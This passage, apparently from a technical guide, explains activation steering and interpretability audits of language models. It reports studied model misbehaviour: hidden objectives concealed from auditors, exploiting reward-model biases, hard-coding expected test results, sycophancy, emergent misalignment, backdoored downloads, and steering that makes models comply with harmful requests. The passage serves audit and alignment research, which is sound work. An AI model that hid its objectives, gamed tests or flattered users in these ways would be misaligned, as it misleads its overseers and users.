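In 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study why a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared GPT-4o before and after such training and found several features associated with kinds of character. The most influential, which they called the toxic persona, was most active in ordinary text on quotes from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity in the original model produced harmful answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Its activity also helped predict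 which fine-tuned models would misbehave.

This is a better diagnosis than "the model learned bad behaviour from bad data". It suggests that the training strengthened a character the model could already play, which explains why the damage spread beyond code. It also fits the finding that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the good behaviour.

Steering against a suspected cause can also show that it explains only part of the unwanted behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. It also lowered the model's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Steering towards honesty raised the MASK score well above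 its original level, but 20.8% to 24.2% of answers were still misaligned, depending on the form of steering, so the loss of honesty was not the whole problem. The honesty direction was taken from the model before fine-tuning and still worked afterwards, which is some evidence that directions keep their meaning.

Auditors can make the same comparison with single neurons, without a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. The fine-tuned models included some with backdoors, some with the broad misalignment OpenAI studied, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also report that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in earlier training, which agrees with OpenAI's account. Comparing neurons is easier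 if each has a stable meaning. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

### Steering a candidate up and down

Raising a candidate attribute tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and lowering it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations.

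The researchers then edited the descriptions, replacing "rewarded" with "penalised", and built a steering vector from the change:

v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding this vector at a single token of the prompt made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector. Every answer was still a number. The edit reversed only the described reward, without specifying odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that the model's choice depended on that reward.

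Lowering a candidate is more informative than raising it, because raising it can create a behaviour that the model would never show by itself. If the company pushes its assistant hard enough towards rudeness, the assistant will be rude, and the company will have learned nothing about the assistant's normal replies. Lowering a candidate can also mislead, as happened with the sceptic vector that reduced Gemma's sycophancy. The candidate should at least be active on the unsteered outputs that prompted the audit.

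### A model with a hidden objective

An audit is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

Many language models learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Anthropic trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly found in all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to cater to 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed chocolate in recipes where it did not belong still had to discover the cause, which was that the model was exploiting errors that the documents attributed to reward models.

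Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. When later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE only if its training data included the invented documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating text.

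They repeated the exercise with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on generic text, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help. The phrase "known reward model biases" sometimes appeared in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the habits, which let some agents identify the cause without seeing any training data. Success was still rare, at 12% to 15% of runs with the natural language autoencoder and under 3% without it, according to *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Can Read Claude's Mind*, a post on DEV Community.

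The autoencoder had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. It was also sensitive to the choice of layer. Versions trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

Searching the training data was often the better method. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the documents, found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them further. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and searched it first. A company that has its own fine-tuning data should search it before building elaborate tools, and shouldn't assume that the problem came from the most recent data.

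### AuditBench

Testing auditing tools on one model isn't enough to tell which work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They trained each behaviour into the models using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, some by showing them evasive replies and others by also penalising confessions.

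An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model in 16 runs with each of 13 sets of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery, which shows in ordinary replies, but it identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs.

The best tools needed no access to activations. They used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The most successful of these gave the audited model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format.

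Tools that looked inside the model gave mixed results. An SAE raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, because its features pointed the investigator towards AI policy. Overall, however, it helped little. For example, in models that cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator still asked only general coding questions.

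The models trained on demonstrations and with penalties for confessing were the hardest to audit. On these, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why a poor steering tool can be worse than none

One AuditBench tool steered the model towards honesty and showed the investigator a steered and an unsteered reply to each question. The tool lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its limited effort on these false leads. The researchers chose the steering strength based on how often steered replies revealed the true behaviour while remaining coherent, and this score doesn't penalise false confessions.

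A calculation with invented numbers shows how much false confessions matter. Suppose one model in ten has a secret loyalty, and 60% of those models confess to it when steered. If half of the models without a secret loyalty also confess when steered, a confession raises the probability of a secret loyalty only from 10% to 12%. If just 5% of them do, a confession raises it to 57%.

Herbster and colleagues replaced the honesty tool with one of their own and tested it on the AuditBench models that had learned from invented documents. Their results for the two groups of models, one for each way of training against confession, were:

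| Investigator's tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat without steering | 0.42–0.44 |
| Original honesty steering | 0.35–0.39 |
| New honesty steering | 0.83–0.91 |

The two steering tools differed in several ways at once:

| | Original tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | One pair of transcripts, one honest and one deceptive | 50 scenarios, with Llama's own honest and dishonest answers |
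| Activations | Last token of each transcript | Average over the whole answer |
| Source of the vector | Each audited model separately | The original Llama, once |
| Layer | 40 | 26 |
| Edit | The same push at every token | A push only at tokens that read as dishonest |

Using 50 scenarios reduces the influence of accidental differences that a single pair leaves in the vector. The new scenarios were also closer to the auditor's task. In each one, the model was told about a specific failure it had committed, and a user then asked about it. Answers that left out the failure counted as dishonest. The resulting vector may track whether the model discloses what it knows about itself, rather than a general readiness to confess.

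Herbster and colleagues credit both the new data and the selective edit but did not test them separately on AuditBench. Their MASK results suggest that the vector and the layer mattered more than the selective edit. Applying the new vector equally to every token raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%, about as much as their two selective edits, which reached 75.5% and 81.2%. The selective edits may still be useful in an audit if they leave the model more coherent.

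The result suggests that honesty steering is a useful audit tool after all, but not clearly the best one. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups of models by giving them varied raw text to continue. Herbster and colleagues also didn't report results for models trained on demonstrations, where the other tools struggled most. And every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a harmless model. Before trusting a steered confession, the company should ask the original open model the same questions with the same steering. If that model confesses too, the confession probably comes from the steering vector.

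### Testing whether an effect is specific

Random vectors of the same length are the usual control for a steering effect, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disturbance instead. They measure how far a vector changes the model's predictions *p* on unrelated prompts:

κ = E[D(p ‖ p_steered)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They scale every vector until κ lies between 0.09 and 0.11 before comparing the vectors' effects on the behaviour.

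They applied this to an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, built by difference of means. On 128 questions, the vector shifted the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds: fully random vectors, random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most, and vectors recomputed after swapping the labels in a random selection of the matched pairs.

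| Control vectors | Effect exceeded by only 5% of them | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Swapped labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The fully random vectors are an easy test because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real vector. The vectors with swapped labels are a harder test, but many of them are partial copies of the real vector, a problem Luo and colleagues call alignment leakage. All four that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

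A small example shows how it happens. Let three matched pairs have the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose average is (2, 0). Swapping the labels in the first pair turns its difference into (−2, 0), and the average becomes (0.67, 0). Scaled back to its original length, this is (2, 0) again, exactly the vector it was meant to test. Leakage is worst when all the pairs differ in much the same direction, which is also what a careful researcher tries to achieve. Luo and colleagues predict its extent from the pair differences *dᵢ* and the direction *u* of their average:

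A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is close to 1 when the pairs agree and leakage is severe. It was 0.61 for the sycophancy vector, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not necessarily lower it. Leakage limits what the label-swapping test can distinguish but does not invalidate it, so the team recommends publishing A and the cosines of the control vectors with the result.

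The sycophancy vector failed the standard the team had set in advance. It beat the first two kinds of control but narrowly missed the threshold against the third. It also failed a separate test of its weakest effects, because at least seven of the 128 questions moved clearly in the wrong direction. The team doesn't know how sensitive that second test is, so the failure leaves the vector's specificity unproven rather than disproved. Vectors that make a model continue English text in French met the standard in two models, so it is attainable, but they no longer passed when the statistical assumptions were relaxed slightly.

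The company should scale its control vectors so that they disturb the model as much as the flattery vector does, include controls with swapped labels, and check how closely the controls align with the flattery vector. Passing these tests would show that the effect is specific to the flattery vector's direction, but not that this direction causes the unsteered assistant to flatter. To show that, the company needs other evidence, such as flattering replies in its fine-tuning data or a prompt change that stops the flattery.

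### Planted and natural behaviours

Most of the success rates above are for behaviours that researchers planted, which are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas an unwanted behaviour that develops throughout training may be spread more widely. Success also depends on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a naturally misbehaving model would resemble.

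An auditor who finds a planted loyalty can check it against what the researchers did, but one who finds an unexpected natural behaviour has to establish separately that it is real. This problem also arises in models with planted behaviours, because Llama had quirks of its own before anyone added another, and an investigator may report one of those and receive no credit for it. The language switching in Opus 4.6 is valuable evidence despite being a single case, because nobody had planted it and the training data confirmed the explanation.

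A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean. The sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models advertised as having their refusal direction removed, and whoever removed it could also have added a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues looked for a single push that would switch off the backdoors across a family of test models without breaking the models, and found none. If the company had built its assistant on such a download, replacing it with a model from a trusted source would be better than relying on a clean audit.

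## Choosing the form, place and strength of an edit

If the audit finds a flattery direction that the company trusts, the company must then choose what kind of edit to make along it, at which layers and tokens, and how strongly. The basic edit, h′ = h + αv, shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, which is often a poor fit for a fault that appears in only some replies.

### What to do along the direction

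Let *v* be a unit vector, and let *c* = *h* · *v* be the component of an activation *h* along *v*. Suppose two tokens have components of 3 and −4.

| Operation | New activation | 3 and −4 become | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add α = 5 | h + αv | 8 and 1 | A tone that is wrong everywhere, such as curtness |
| Clamp to t = 5 | h + (t − c)v | 5 and 5 | A required trait that comes and goes |
| Remove | h − cv | 0 and 0 | Answers that depend on something they should ignore, such as a customer's apparent gender |
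| Cap from above at τ = 2 | h − max(c − τ, 0)v | 2 and −4 | A trait that does harm only in excess, such as flattery |
| Cap from below at τ = 2 | h − min(c − τ, 0)v | 3 and 2 | Gradual loss of a wanted trait |
| Reflect | h − 2cv | −3 and 4 | Swapping an attribute for its opposite |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.8 | Same length, new angle | 4 and 4, if both activations have length 5 | Models that break when activations grow |
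| Add 5 only if c < 0 | h + αv, or h unchanged | 3 and 1 | A fault in a few replies |

The upper cap suits flattery because it lowers the first token's value and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting 5 would also lower the first, but it would push the second to −9, perhaps below any value the model produces without an edit. Removal would raise the second from −4 to 0, adding flattery to a reply that had little. Zero isn't necessarily neutral, since ordinary text may average well above or below it.

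Rotation affects more than *c*. If the first activation has length 5, its component along *v* is 3 and its component in the other directions is 4. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.8 raises the first to 4 and reduces the second to 3, so the other attributes shrink.

The choice also affects how fast the model runs. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can be merged into the weights of a suitable layer, so the model runs at its original speed. Adding, clamping, removing and reflecting are all affine, but caps, rotations and conditional edits are not and have to run as extra steps.

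### Which layer

Researchers usually find the layer by searching. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a two-stage search on validation data, meaning examples kept apart from the final test. The first stage steers each layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and picks the layer where the probability of the behaviour differs most between the two. The second tries nine strengths from −2 to 2 on that layer and the four on either side of it. In a model with 32 layers, this takes 118 steered settings, while a full search would take 256. The final choice considers gains in both directions. The company only wants less flattery, so it could rank layers by the reduction alone.

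Measurements made before any steering can also narrow the choice of layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses 500 differences between contrasting examples per attribute and measures how closely they agree in direction at each layer. Steering at a suitable strength was more likely to work well at layers with high agreement. But these are also the layers where alignment leakage makes the label-swapping test least informative.

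Moving an edit by a few layers can change how well it works. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues found that steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering towards compassion at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, strong uniform steering towards compassion badly damaged the text.

The best layer for adding a direction may not be the one it came from. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that correct themselves mid-answer despite steering. It took SAE features from layer 50 of the same Llama model and got better results by adding them at layer 33, but "better" partly meant clearer self-correction, which the company would not want. The researchers suspect that an earlier edit leaves more layers in which the model can correct for it.

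The best layer can also differ between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor that chooses a layer for each input, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts both which layers to use and how many. Exhaustive search takes a lot of compute even for fixed sets of layers. Finding the best sets of three for comparison took 992,000 steered runs per configuration in the second paper.

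### Which tokens

The company can apply an edit to the prompt, the reply or both. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit to the prompt still affects the reply after the edit has stopped. The affected words in the reply then become context for the words that follow.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how long an edit has to last. They began steering at the last prompt token and stopped after a short span, sometimes after that single token. Compared with continuous steering across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control and preserved more of the model's general ability. It even affected the format of final answers that followed a stretch of reasoning.

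They also prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head (one of the units that pass information between tokens) as adding a token to the prompt. The proof holds everything else in the model fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent overall, but it helps explain why a brief edit can work like an instruction.

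A compromise is to steer strongly at the start of a reply and weaken the edit as the reply grows. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) does this and rescales each edited activation to its original norm, to avoid the damage that constant steering does to multi-step reasoning.

If the assistant flatters mainly in its opening sentence, the company should try a brief edit first. A fault that builds up over a long conversation needs an edit that stays active.

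### How strong

Increasing the strength doesn't simply produce more of the attribute. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model steered by difference of means. In that model, the probability of each next token *z* changes as follows:

p(z | α) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

M(z) is the token's average log-probability after texts that have the attribute, minus its average after texts that lack it. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Here is an invented case in which "good" has M = 1, "brilliant" has M = 2 and neutral wording has M = 0:

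| α | Neutral wording | "Good" | "Brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The probability of "good" rises to a peak at a strength of about 2.25, then falls as "brilliant" becomes more likely. At high strengths the model produces almost nothing but "brilliant", which is why strong steering ends in repetition. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens unrelated to the attribute peak earlier than related ones. A useful range lies between these peaks, where the attribute is prominent but the vocabulary is still varied. The simplified model unrealistically treats each attribute as a separate set of words, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions. The peaks also shift with the context, so no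 single strength is best for every prompt.

The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow, and it can differ between prompts. One experiment tried to make Llama 3.1 8B keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower, as Anthropic's 2024 demonstration Golden Gate Claude did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The experimenters found an SAE feature for the tower at layer 15 and added its direction at various strengths. When they asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 made it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When they asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model mention the tower.

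They then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. The text began to mention the tower when the strength reached about half the typical activation size at that layer, and it became less fluent at the same point. Higher strengths produced strings such as "E E E E E" that didn't mention the tower. Activation size grew roughly in proportion to the layer number, so a strength that works at layer 15 would be too weak in much later layers.

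At the best strength, on 400 prompts, a language model acting as judge scored the replies 1.03 out of 2 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the user's instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The unsteered model scored higher on all three when it was simply told to mention the tower. Clamping the feature made the tower appear more often than adding did, without further harm, although adding had worked better in an earlier benchmark on Gemma models. A mild penalty on repeated words and less random sampling improved fluency. Steering eight tower features across four layers was barely better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant or because noise in the scores hid a better combination.

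The company can also set the strength by its effect, as it does for control vectors. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, scale each vector until the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5. The company could start with a similar rule, then adjust the strength using a varied sample of its customers' messages.

### Editing only where the fault appears

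Much of the damage from steering falls on tokens that needed no change, so several methods try to leave those tokens alone. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) sets a minimum activation along one direction and changes only the tokens that fall below it. This direction separates a chat model's normal assistant character from other characters it can play. Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. Harmful replies were more common after such drift.

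The edit, called activation capping, raises the component along the axis to a threshold τ whenever it falls below τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded, which was close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers chose the settings for activation capping by experiment rather than by deriving an optimum mathematically. They tried many thresholds and ranges of layers and kept those with the best trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving ability. On 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, the best settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. The researchers used these same tests to choose the settings,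 so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. In replayed conversations, capping also stopped Qwen from encouraging a user's delusion of having discovered a conscious AI.

The method assumes that one axis captures the assistant character and that its normal range is the same for all users. The second assumption fails across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. English was the only language in which the model's default state lay above the English threshold. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. A company with customers in several languages needs to check its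 threshold in each one.

Herbster and colleagues use a classifier to decide which tokens to edit. They call their approach projection-aware steering, because it depends on each token's component along an honesty direction. Tokens above the classifier's boundary *m* stay as they are. One version moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target *s*, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

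h′ = h + (s − c)v or h′ = h + 2α(m − c)v

With m = 0, s = 5 and α = 1, tokens at 3 and −4 end up at 3 and 5 in the first version, and at 3 and 4 in the second. The versions differ more for a token just below the boundary. For example, a token at −0.1 ends up at 5 in the first version and at 0.1 in the second.

Both versions restored honesty about as well as uniform steering when a system prompt told the model to be dishonest. Uniform steering, however, lowered scores on all three ability tests and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved ability best, and moving tokens to a target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama for honesty. There, activations from ordinary questions fell near or below the boundary, so the edit changed them too. The method depends on neutral text falling on the honest side of the boundary between honest and dishonest replies, but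 the classifier's training data included no neutral examples.

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) adds such examples. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text from a neutral control set. The classifier's output *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of any chosen edit T each token receives:

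h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

If the edit *T* adds 5, a token at 3 with gate value *g* = 0.1 moves to 3.5, and a token at −4 with *g* = 0.9 moves to 0.5. In the basic version, the classifier is trained only for accuracy, so the gate works with many existing edits. The method assumes that a linear classifier can separate the two kinds of text, and that one trained on averages over whole sentences also works on single tokens. If the classifier can't separate them, *g* stays near 0.5 and every token receives about half the edit.

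The team used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones as targets and 32 more as controls. They allowed each method to raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5% and to lower the MMLU score by at most 3%. Within those limits, difference-of-means steering cut the toxicity of Qwen 2.5 7B's replies from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate cut it to 9.8%. CAST, an earlier method that either steers an input or leaves it unsteered, reached 11.1%. The company's equivalent control set would be ordinary, polite replies without flattery.

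### Finding the least disruptive change

Even a token that needs editing has other attributes worth preserving. MidSteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, looks for the affine edit that replaces one concept with another while changing activations as little as possible:

minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

*X* is an activation, Z₁ marks texts about the old concept and Z₂ marks texts about the new one. The covariance constraint requires edited activations to have the same linear relationship to the old concept as the original activations had to the new one. If there is no new concept, the right-hand side is zero and the formula gives the best affine removal. Gaintseva and colleagues also prove that the simple removal h − cv is optimal when activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations don't meet these conditions,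 so MidSteer corrects for this with statistics from 50,000 samples. MidSteer assumes that the old concept can be detected linearly at the chosen layer.

MidSteer's clearest advantage over simple reflection is that it can change one concept into another without also doing the reverse. In the image generator SDXL, simple reflection turned horses into motorcycles but also motorcycles into horses. On prompts that asked for motorcycles, it lowered a score for how well pictures matched the word "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9. MidSteer kept that score at 70.7 and still turned horses into motorcycles.

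MidSteer also reduced toxicity in Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness or damaging unrelated concepts. Simple steering at the same nominal strength failed to reduce toxicity and badly damaged unrelated concepts. But MidSteer needed five times its standard strength to achieve this, and its proof of optimality applies only at the standard strength.

COAST, from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, starts from a required cosine *a* between the edited activation *x* and the steering vector. It keeps the activation's length fixed and minimises a weighted measure of change:

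minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = ‖h‖ and cos(x, v) = a

In three dimensions, the activations that meet both conditions form a circle, and COAST searches it for the least harmful point. The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so the penalty for change is largest along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The method assumes that this penalty reflects real damage, and Nguyen and colleagues support the assumption with a correlation stronger than −0.9 between the penalty and accuracy on six benchmarks. However, they obtained the correlation by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering would lower accuracy and raise many other measures of change too.

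Tests of COAST steered models to comply with harmful requests. At the same success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than adding a vector did. Its gains over the simplest rotation, which turns the activation straight towards *v*, were small. Average success rose from 52.7% to 54.8% in Llama-3.2-3B and fell from 7.6% to 6.9% in Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which a company can do without estimating Σ.

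All these methods measure an edit's effect on activations, whereas SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), from Chalnev and colleagues, measures its effect on the text the model then writes. They generate text with and without a steering vector, run both sets through an SAE and take the difference in average feature activations. A feature's effect on the text can differ from what activates it. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it produces the digits of years.

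After measuring 50,000 vectors, they fit a linear rule, y = xM + b, that predicts the change in features *y* from the vector *x*. To target feature *j*, they combine two directions:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term favours the target feature, and the second counteracts the changes that steering tends to cause with any vector. The method assumes that effects are roughly linear and that the dictionary contains a feature for the desired attribute, so feature splitting is a problem here too.

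Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics and multiplied a topic score by a coherence score, each between 0 and 1. At each method's best strength, SAE-TS averaged 0.36, difference of means 0.22 and the SAE's own directions 0.13. Much of the lead comes from the London topic, on which SAE-TS scored 0.54 and the other two methods almost nothing. The replies were only 32 tokens long and came from a model without chat training. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, difference of means sometimes did better than SAE-TS. A company with a chat assistant should therefore compare the two methods on full replies before committing to 50,000 measurements for SAE-TS.

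## Testing whether the edit works, and whether a prompt would do better

After choosing an edit, the company has to test whether it improves the replies. Suppose it runs the edit on 100 customer messages and scores each reply +1 if it became less flattering and −1 if it became more flattering. If 70 replies score +1 and 30 score −1, the average is +0.4, which suggests moderate success but doesn't show that the edit made 30 of the replies worse.

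Researchers call inputs that move the wrong way anti-steerable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counts them on multiple-choice questions, where each question *x* has one answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and one answer y⁻ that doesn't. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

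m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

The effect of steering on a question is the steered value of *m* minus the unsteered value, and the question is anti-steerable if the effect is negative. If steering raises *m* from −1.0 to −0.3, the effect is +0.7, but *m* is still negative, so the model is still more likely to give the unwanted answer. A question counts as anti-steerable whether *m* falls by 0.01 or by 5, so it helps to measure how far *m* falls as well as how often.

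A model samples its words when it writes free text, so one reply can be more flattering than another even when the model hasn't changed. The company should therefore generate several replies to each message with the edit and several without it, and compare how flattering the two sets are on average before calling the message anti-steerable.

### Predicting where an edit will work

Braun trained difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and tested every vector on 500 new questions. Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others. One predictor of success was how closely the training differences agreed, measured as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector.

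Sets of pairs can differ in this agreement and still produce the same vector. Three pairs with differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and their mean cosine with that average is 0.93. Three pairs with differences (2, 0), (2, 6) and (2, −6) also average to (2, 0), but their mean cosine with it is only 0.54, so the vector summarizes them poorly.

The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two classes. Steering is less reliable if activations from flattering and plain replies overlap heavily along the vector. Braun also built vectors from seven different prompt formats. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to do well or badly on the same behaviours. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to help with a behaviour that is hard to steer. Braun attributes the difficulty to the model not representing such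 behaviours along a single straight line.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 data sets. Their outcome was the slope of *m* as the steering strength increases, which they call steerability. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

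Here *v* is the difference between the class averages, and the total variance of a class is the sum of its variances over all dimensions. If *v* has length 2 and each class has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each class instead has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25.

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for a little over half of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the data set and, separately, for the layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector has missed its attribute. These are correlations on multiple-choice questions, so a vector with a high ratio is worth trying but still needs to be tested on real replies.

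Other signs appear only once the model starts writing. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts at many steering strengths. They labelled a reply under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it failed to answer the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. They excluded cases where the unsteered model already expressed the concept.

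Depending on the model and method, steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of replies. These averages include strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer (7% to 15%) than habits such as asking a clarifying question (13% to 30%).

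The team then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens. It compares the model's activations on those tokens with and without the edit, at several layers. For difference-of-means vectors on concepts that were not in its training data, it scored about 0.72 out of 1 on macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally. Over-steering was the easiest outcome to recognise. When the classifier mislabelled a successful reply, it most often labelled it under-steered.

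This is accurate enough to search for a strength with much less computation. The company could generate a few tokens at each strength, rank the strengths by their predicted chance of success, and finish only the most promising replies. In the team's test, this found a working strength 98% as often as generating a full reply at every strength, with about 11% as many tokens.

### Scoring a steered reply

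Multiple-choice scores are cheap and exact, but customers don't ask the assistant to pick between A and B. For free text, the most widely used scheme asks a language model to give each reply three marks of 0, 1 or 2: *C* for how clearly the reply expresses the concept, *I* for its relevance to the instruction, and *F* for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

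The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a reply with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

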